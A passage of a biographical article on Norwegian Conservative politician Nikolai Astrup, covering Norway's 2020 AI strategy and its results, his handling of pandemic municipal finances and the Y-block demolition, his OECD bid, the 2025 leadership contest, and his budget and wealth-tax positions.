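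These priorities were reasonable for a government that mostly wanted to process applications and invoices. But the ministry gave no argument for its view of how far away human-like AI was, and it said only that it intended to revise the strategy at suitable intervals. A fixed date would have been useful because the field was moving so fast.

### Money and ambition

None of the strategy's 51 measures came with a set amount of money. The Research Council of Norway had no dedicated AI programme, and the strategy did not create one. AI projects competed for general ICT funds. In 2019, almost 400 million kroner, over 40 per cent of the council's ICT grants, went to AI, robotics and the management of large datasets. Companies could use a general tax deduction for research. Sweden, by contrast, offered grants of up to 500,000 Swedish kronor for an organisation's first AI project, and a private foundation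 there was funding a research programme with a budget of 3 billion kronor up to 2026.

The ministry argued that a small country cannot be excellent at everything, so Norway should concentrate on fields where it was already strong, such as health, energy and the sea, and take the lead in applying AI.

Morten Dalsmo, an executive at the research institute SINTEF, disagreed. In a talk on 4 March 2020, *Nasjonal AI-strategi* (Dalsmo, 2020), he called the national effort as a whole too fragmented and too small. He thought that being world champion at adopting new technology was not enough and that Norwegian companies had to become digital leaders in their own markets. He also thought the follow-up of the strategy would be important. Some years later, Morten Irgens and Christen Krogh of Oslo Metropolitan University were harsher. In *Hva vil egentlig regjeringen vil bruke KI-milliarden på*, they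 called the 2020 strategy "already failed" and feared that Norway would again put too little weight on helping to develop the technology.

All three worked for institutions that stood to gain from more research money. But their objection has merit, because a country that only applies AI still needs people who understand it well enough to choose, test and repair it. The ministry itself wrote that Norway needed advanced expertise for this, but did not say what it would cost. A later government accepted part of the criticism and set aside a billion kroner for AI research over five years, with plans for four to six research centres.

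### Results by 2024

The official status list from September 2024 marks 31 of the 51 measures as followed up, 18 as under way, one as stopped and one as not begun. The Data Protection Authority set up its sandbox in 2020 and was still running it in September 2024. Norway joined the EU's programmes for digital technology and supercomputing, and the online course became available through the technical university in Trondheim. In June 2021, the Storting changed the law to make it easier to use health data for AI.

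The total slightly overstates the strategy's results. The programme for start-ups counts as followed up, although it opened in January 2021 and closed in 2023. So does cooperation with the University of Oslo on clear legal language, under an agreement that ended in January 2024. The aim of basing Norwegian AI on ethical principles also counts, partly because the strategy itself contains the principles. Guidance on responsible AI for public agencies did not appear until June 2023, and only in a trial version.

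The stopped measure was a large national platform for analysing health data. The government abandoned it after the Schrems II judgment, in which the EU's highest court restricted transfers of personal data to the United States, and chose to build on existing data services at three universities instead. The measure nobody had begun concerned who owns an AI system that a public agency and a company develop together. The reason given was that the public sector was still at an early stage with AI, as the ministry had also said in 2020.

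Work on transparency requirements for public AI systems and on powers for supervisory authorities was still under way. Later policy has largely superseded Astrup's in these areas. The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, replaces voluntary principles with binding rules, and Norway began work on adopting it through the EEA. A new national digitalisation strategy, *Fremtidens digitale Norge*, took over several unfinished measures.

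The government also set bolder targets. In April 2024 Karianne Tung, then the responsible minister, wanted 80 per cent of the public sector to use AI by 2025. Lisa Reutter, who had co-written the 2019 survey of public agencies that Astrup's ministry relied on, found this so unrealistic that she almost had to laugh, according to Digi.no's *Digitaliseringsministeren får kritikk for offentlig KI-mål* (2024). She wanted agencies to identify problems before solutions. In her survey, most difficulties concerned law, data protection and organisational culture, which a target does not remove.

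### The post after Astrup

When Astrup moved to the local government portfolio on 24 January 2020, Linda Hofstad Helleland took over as Minister of Regional Development and Digitalisation. She had lost her own cabinet post in the reshuffle that created Astrup's digitalisation post. Her new role also covered regional policy, but the digital tasks stayed much the same. In a talk to the telecoms industry that October, *Mine prioriteringer i ekompolitikken* (Helleland, 2020), she said the government's broadband target was within reach.

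The Labour-led government that took office in October 2021 had no digitalisation minister. Two years later, Labour and its coalition partner, the Centre Party, agreed that Labour would get an additional minister for digitalisation, according to Datacenter Forum's summary of a report by the broadcaster NRK. Labour's Karianne Tung, who had been running a technology business association in Trondheim, became Minister of Digitalisation and Public Governance on 16 October 2023.

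On 1 January 2024 Tung got her own ministry, which Astrup had not had, with 130 employees from the local government ministry. It oversees the Digitalisation Agency, the communications authority and the Data Protection Authority, according to the Norwegian Government's *Department of Digitalisation Policy*. Tung's job was also wider than Astrup's and included the state's policy as an employer, its buildings and the administration of the county governors. Torgeir Micaelsen, also of the Labour Party, succeeded her on 11 September 2026.

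## Local government minister, opposition politician and leadership candidate, 2020–2026

On 24 January 2020, after the Progress Party left the government, Solberg moved Monica Mæland to the justice ministry. Astrup, who had presented the national AI strategy ten days earlier, replaced Mæland as Minister of Local Government and Modernisation. He held the post until 14 October 2021, longer than either of his earlier ministerial posts.

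For the first time he headed a ministry himself, although Helleland, his successor on digital policy, worked alongside him. The Ministry of Local Government and Modernisation lists a wide range of responsibilities for him:

- municipal finances, local administration and elections
- planning, housing, building policy and national mapping
- administrative policy, the state's policy as an employer, and its buildings
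- the county governors, who represent the state in the regions
- the government's work on the UN Sustainable Development Goals
- contact with the Royal House

Astrup knew the development goals from his year as aid minister, and his task now was to apply them in Norway. Municipalities run schools, care for the elderly and decide how land is used, so a country cannot reach many of the goals without them. He urged ministries and municipalities to build the goals into their work, an approach specialists call localisation, and Norway was among the first countries to try it. The goals are so broad that a municipality can connect almost anything it already does to one of them, so adopting them is weak evidence that it has changed what it does.

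### Municipal finances in the pandemic

Seven weeks after Astrup took over, Norway went into lockdown. Municipalities had to pay for protective equipment and extra staff while losing fees from closed nurseries, and the counties lost most of their income from bus and tram tickets. On 19 March the Storting resolved that the state should compensate them for unreasonable losses, according to Regjeringen's *Delrapport fra arbeidsgruppen*. Debate that spring centred on how large those losses would be.

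KS, the municipalities' association, estimated on 30 April that the pandemic would cost the municipalities between 12.5 and 20 billion kroner in 2020 and the counties another 5.5 to 6.8 billion. The Socialist Left Party (SV) wanted to give them ten billion immediately as a first instalment. When the government offered much less in its revised budget on 12 May, SV's Karin Andersen called it a dark day for the municipalities. She feared mass layoffs, because municipalities cannot legally overspend their budgets. She said in SV's *Oppsummering av regjeringens opplegg for kommunene* (2020) that it was sad that Astrup did not take this seriously, and recommended that he visit some of the places that would have to dismiss staff.

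On 25 May, Astrup replied to SV's proposal in Kommunal- og moderniseringsdepartementet's *Dokument 8:103 S (2019–2020)* (2020), a letter to the Storting's local government committee. He put the net loss at only 5.3 billion kroner, mainly because he expected low wage and price growth to save the municipalities and counties 9.1 billion. He set 10.8 billion in support against this loss: 6.5 billion the Storting had already approved, 2.1 billion in the revised budget and 2.2 billion from a temporary cut in employers' contributions. He saw no liquidity crisis and no need for more money "at the present time". SV objected that the savings came largely from municipal employees' wages.

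Nine days later he announced another 5.7 billion kroner for the municipal sector, according to Statsforvalteren's *Tiltak i kommunesektoren for å ta Norge ut av krisen* (2020). The government presented this money as a way to get the economy moving, so the announcement did not strictly contradict the letter.

A working group of officials and municipal representatives later calculated what the first year had cost. Its figures for 2020 appear in Regjeringen's *Sluttrapport for 2021 fra arbeidsgruppen som skal kartlegge økonomiske konsekvenser av covid-19-situasjonen* (2022), and they differ a good deal from Astrup's:

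| Billion kroner, 2020 | Astrup, May 2020 | Working group |
|---|---|---|
| Extra costs and lost fees | 9.1 | 14.4 |
| Lost tax revenue | 5.3 | 3.8 |
| Savings from lower wage and price growth | −9.1 | −6.9 |
| Net loss | 5.3 | 11.3 |

The loss was about twice what Astrup had expected, so Andersen was right that the estimate was too low. Before savings, the loss came to 18.2 billion kroner, close to the bottom of KS's range. But the 10.8 billion Astrup had counted in May would nearly have covered the loss after savings, and by the end of the year the state had granted 11.7 billion in compensation on top of the cut in employers' contributions. In 2021 the extra costs and lost income came to 16.1 billion and the compensation to 18.3 billion. The working group warned against comparing losses and grants directly, because it had left out costs that earmarked grants already covered.

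The sector as a whole therefore seems to have recovered its losses, but individual municipalities may not have, because the state distributed much of the support by its ordinary criteria rather than by actual losses. The working group also had the least information about the smallest municipalities. Its survey for 2021 covered all 12 of the largest municipalities but only 21 of the 309 with fewer than 25,000 inhabitants.

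### The Y-block

Astrup's most controversial act as minister was to carry out a decision by others to demolish the Y-block, a low concrete building in Oslo's government quarter. The architect Erling Viksjø designed it, and Carl Nesjar sandblasted two murals by Pablo Picasso into its walls. On 22 July 2011 a terrorist's bomb in the quarter killed eight people and damaged several ministry buildings, including the Y-block, though it did not damage the Y-block's structure badly enough to require demolition. The government nevertheless decided in May 2014 to tear it down and keep the taller H-block next to it, and confirmed this in a zoning plan in February 2017, according to Statsbygg's *Y-blokken* (2020). The Storting approved the decision in June 2019.

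Protests and appeals delayed the work. *State takes U-turn on disputed Y-blokka* (newsinenglish.no, 2019) reported that Mæland refused to reconsider the matter as late as November 2019 and then had to back down. The county governor upheld the demolition permit on 21 February 2020, four weeks after Astrup took office, and by the end of the month his ministry had told Statsbygg, the state's property manager, to start preparing.

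The National Association of Norwegian Architects and the National Trust of Norway sued to have the plan and permit declared invalid. On 7 April the Oslo District Court refused to halt the work while it waited to hear the case in August. Astrup said he was pleased that the state could now build an open and green government quarter, "even if it means that the Y-blokka has to give way", according to Kunstkritikk's *Oslo District Court Does Not Stop Demolition of Y-blokka*. His ministry then told Statsbygg to go ahead.

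Opposition grew that spring. Oslo's city council, which had accepted the demolition in 2016, asked the state on 22 April to reconsider. Two chief curators at the Museum of Modern Art in New York wrote to Astrup and Solberg in May that moving the murals would go against Picasso's intentions. Astrup answered that he had heard nothing new. In Kunstkritikk's *‘The Norwegian state won’t listen to counterarguments’*, Gisle Løkken, president of the architects' association, said the state had "lost all credibility" in protecting art and architecture.

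Three SV members of the Storting then proposed a pause until the court had heard the case. Astrup set out his defence in a letter to the committee, Kommunal- og moderniseringsdepartementet's *Dokument 8:106 S (2019-2020)* (2020). His main argument was security, as the police had advised in 2011 that the ministries should be in one place, and the Ring 1 road, a main route through central Oslo, runs beneath the site. He wrote that ministers and their staff could not safely work above a road with uncontrolled traffic, and that the government had found no way to reroute it. Each month's delay, he added, would cost 30–50 million kroner, and the court was very unlikely to reach a different conclusion in August. He considered the choice political, not legal, in any case, and wrote that the process was not undemocratic just because the opponents had lost the argument.

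Astrup had a good case on procedure, since elected bodies had considered the demolition of the Y-block several times. The security argument was less complete, because it ruled out the building as a ministry but not for other uses. One critic, Even Smith Wergeland of the Oslo School of Architecture and Design, complained that politicians had set out to remove it without looking into those uses. He also thought the much larger new buildings would make the area more cramped. Astrup's best answer was that the ministries needed the space, an argument that depended on the earlier decision to gather them all there.

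A pause until August would have cost perhaps 200 million kroner, at the top of his own range. That was a real expense but a small one for a project of many billions, and going ahead risked demolishing the building before the court could save it. On 3 June the Storting rejected the pause by a large majority, according to Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Why demolish the Y-Block?* (2020). Workers removed the two murals for use in the new quarter and demolished the rest of the building during 2020. ICOMOS, the international council on monuments, called this Norway's biggest loss of cultural heritage since 1945 in its *Heritage Alert*.

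### Opposition and the OECD

Solberg's government lost the September 2021 election. Høyre made Astrup its spokesman on energy and the environment, and he returned to the committee where he had started in 2009. Electricity prices reached record levels that winter, so energy mattered more to voters than it had in his first term. He sat on the committee until September 2025.

A year into the term, Astrup sought a job abroad as Norway's nominee to chair the Development Assistance Committee of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The committee's 31 members decide what donors may count as aid, including whether a country can count the cost of housing refugees at home or giving away surplus vaccines.

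His rivals were Carsten Staur, Denmark's ambassador to the OECD, and the French diplomat Pierre Duquesne. Staur, 68, had run the Danish aid agency for six years, while Astrup, 44, had been development minister for one. *The three-man race to replace Moorehead as DAC chair* (Chadwick, 2022) quotes from the statements all three sent to the members. Astrup wrote that international cooperation was "not working as it should" and that rivalry between the great powers would harm development. He wanted national aid programmes to work more closely with the World Bank and the regional development banks. He promised to protect the definition of aid while looking at how countries pay for global public goods, and he put more weight than Staur on technology and digitalisation. He defended the rule that every member must agree, calling it "a strength not a weakness".

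The members interviewed the candidates on 18 November 2022 and voted at the end of the month. Astrup led the first round, in which Duquesne dropped out, but Staur won the second by 16 votes to 13, with two members supporting neither. Devex's *How donors broke for Denmark in race to chair aid rule-setting body* reported speculation that lobbying from national capitals had decided the result. The ballot was secret, so nobody can check this, and Staur's long experience is enough to explain a narrow win. Astrup would have won if two of Staur's voters had switched to him. The term is four years, so he would probably have been in Paris when Høyre needed a new leader.

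### The leadership contest of 2025

Høyre won 14.6 per cent of the vote in September 2025, down from 20.4 per cent four years earlier. The Progress Party took 23.9 per cent and replaced it as the largest party on the right, while Labour stayed in power. Four days after the election Solberg announced that she would step down after 21 years as leader. Newsinenglish.no's *Conservatives’ leader set to resign, successors sought* listed three likely successors: Ine Eriksen Søreide, the former foreign minister; Henrik Asheim, one of the two deputy leaders; and Peter Frølich, a member of the Storting from Bergen. Other newspapers counted Astrup among the favourites.

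He declared his candidacy on Sunday 26 October, telling the broadcaster TV 2 that he was ready to lead Høyre if the party wanted him. He argued that the party had to find its way back to itself. Members could easily agree with this after such a result, though they might have disagreed about what the party should return to.

He also said he wanted only the leader's job. The reason was geography, according to NRK's *Desse vil Distrikts-Høgre ha inn i leiinga*. If Søreide or Asheim won, a deputy from Oslo would be hard to defend. Søreide came from Oslo and Asheim from neighbouring Akershus, and local branches elsewhere were already complaining about a leadership full of people from the capital. Bergen wanted Frølich in the top three, and Nordland in the north put forward three candidates of its own.

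*Alle venter på beskjed fra Ine Eriksen Søreide* (Strandhagen, 2025) attributed Søreide's delay in giving the party an answer to Solberg's experience in 2004, when Solberg secured the leadership over a weekend, before members had any formal say, and had a difficult start as a result. Søreide was the clear favourite and could probably have done the same, but Strandhagen thought Søreide preferred to let the nominating committee do its work and needed to show an interest in more than defence and foreign affairs.

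For a few days the open contest was between Asheim and Astrup. A 4 November commentary in *Bergens Tidende*, as summarised in Ground News' *Finally some temperature in the leadership battle in Høgre* (2025), cast it as ordinary people against rich people and welcomed it as a fight over the party's soul. Two days later Astrup withdrew and endorsed Søreide. He again ruled himself out as deputy leader, saying the leadership should reflect the whole country.

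The nominating committee unanimously proposed Søreide as leader, Asheim as first deputy and Ola Svenneby as second deputy, and delegates elected Søreide at the party conference of 13–15 February 2026. Høyre's *Informasjon til pressen* (2026) lists Svenneby's home as "Oslo/Innlandet". He had stood for the Storting in Oslo, three places below Astrup on the list, so the requirement for regional balance was looser than Astrup had assumed. The party gave Astrup a featured speech on the conference's second day, before a debate on restructuring the economy.

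### Finance, Europe and the parliamentary group

Astrup lost little by withdrawing from the leadership race. He had become Høyre's finance spokesman in October 2025, before declaring his candidacy, and joined the finance committee on 11 October. On 12 November, six days after leaving the race, he became chair of the Storting's delegation to the EFTA and EEA parliamentary committees, and he also returned to the European Consultative Committee. On 25 February 2026 he became second deputy leader of Høyre's parliamentary group, according to Stortinget's *Astrup, Nikolai (1978-)*.

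His first spring as finance spokesman shows what the job involves. Each May the Norwegian government revises the current year's budget, and the other parties present alternatives. The main question is how much to take from the oil fund, the state's savings from petroleum. Spending this money in Norway raises demand. If the economy is already at full capacity, prices rise faster and Norges Bank, the central bank, has to keep interest rates higher.

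The Labour government proposed using 4.9 billion kroner less oil money than planned. Høyre wanted to cut a further 2.5 billion, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Høyre vil kutte oljepengebruken*. Astrup warned Labour against buying the support of its four partner parties with expensive concessions. He said earlier negotiations of this kind had added billions and made it harder for Norges Bank to lower the interest rate.

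Høyre also wanted tax relief costing 680 million kroner, so it needed to find about 3.2 billion in all. Astrup proposed cutting 1.5 billion from Enova, a state enterprise that gives grants to companies and households for new energy and climate technology, and just over 600 million from a scheme to finance green industry. These two cuts covered about two thirds of the sum. The rest was to come from "some reprioritisation" of aid, including Norwegian embassies' projects in Africa, and from other adjustments. The municipalities would get no increase. Astrup was seeking savings in three fields he had worked in, as a former minister for aid and for local government who had just spent four years as energy spokesman.

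Høyre took interest rates seriously in the proposal but left some details vague. The news agency NTB called the funding unclear. The tax relief was less generous than it sounded. Høyre said a family with two earners would pay 10,000 kroner less, but 680 million kroner would cover only 68,000 such families. Either few families would have received the full amount, or the two figures covered different periods. In the election campaign, Høyre (2025) had promised every employee 1,000 kroner a month.

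Labour and its partners reached a deal without Høyre that added 5.6 billion kroner to the government's proposed budget but kept the use of oil money at 2.7 per cent of the fund, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Sjeføkonom tror ikke på lavere priser etter budsjettenighet*. So the surge in oil spending that Astrup had warned of did not happen. Finance Minister Jens Stoltenberg thought the deal could help slow price growth. Marius Gonsholt Hov, chief economist at Handelsbanken, disagreed. He considered the budget neutral and argued, like Astrup, that a government that wants lower interest rates has to make cuts.

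In the autumn Asheim made the same argument about the 2027 budget. Labour, the Centre Party, SV and Red agreed to use 615.8 billion kroner of oil money, 7.4 billion more than the government had proposed, and to add 2.5 billion in 2026. On 1 December they still lacked a majority because the Greens had not signed. Asheim cited a Statistics Norway calculation that a lasting increase of ten billion kroner in spending on public-sector hiring could raise interest rates by about half a percentage point. This was more an upper limit than a forecast, because the deal spread its 9.9 billion over two years and did not put all of it into new jobs. FriFagbevegelse's *Høyre mener budsjettavtalen øker faren for en ny renteøkning* (2026) reported that Nordea's chief economist called the effect "quite marginal".

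### The wealth tax

Norway taxes people's net wealth every year, which few other European countries do. Høyre has long wanted to cut the tax. Supporters of a cut usually argue that business owners owe the tax even when their company makes a loss, and may have to take money out of the business to pay it. Defenders of the tax answer that it reaches very rich people who arrange to have little taxable income.

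Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre set up a cross-party tax commission after the 2025 election. In Høyre's *Ernas tale til sentralstyret 9.11.25* (2025), Solberg welcomed the search for long-term solutions but suspected that Labour's policy would not match its rhetoric. In June 2026, the commission proposed a large cut in the wealth tax, with a lower rate of 0.25 per cent and an upper rate of 0.75 per cent. Someone with a taxable fortune of 100 million kroner would then pay at most 750,000 kroner a year.

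The proposal put Høyre in an awkward position, because a deal with Labour would probably make a lower rate last but would also mean accepting the tax. According to *Unge Høyre går mot skatteforlik* (Dingsøyr and Nag, 2026), Nicolai Østeby, the leader of the Young Conservatives, wanted to abolish the tax and advised against a deal. The French economist Thomas Piketty, by contrast, warned Støre that cutting the tax would be a "historic mistake".

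Høyre's alternative budget for 2027, which Søreide and Asheim presented in November, would cut the wealth tax by 16.6 billion kroner and income tax by 9.6 billion. After increases in other duties, the total reduction would be 24.6 billion, according to ABC Nyheter's *Høyre vil ha skattekutt på 25 milliarder kroner* (2026). Solberg had campaigned in 2025 on tax cuts of 30 billion over four years. Asheim said the party had never given tax cuts such priority in an alternative budget. Tax cuts raise demand, so they are compatible with Høyre's warnings about interest rates only if the party cuts spending by a similar amount.

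As finance spokesman, Astrup speaks for a party whose tax policy would benefit him personally. A 2017 estimate put his fortune at about $40 million, the largest in the Storting, and he chairs three private companies, Pactum AS, Pactum Beta and Pactum Epsilon. His wealth helps explain *Bergens Tidende*'s description of the leadership contest. It does not weaken the case for a tax cut, since Høyre held the same view under leaders who were not rich. But almost two thirds of the party's proposed cuts to income and wealth tax would go to people who pay wealth tax, and Astrup has to explain to everyone else why these cuts should come first.
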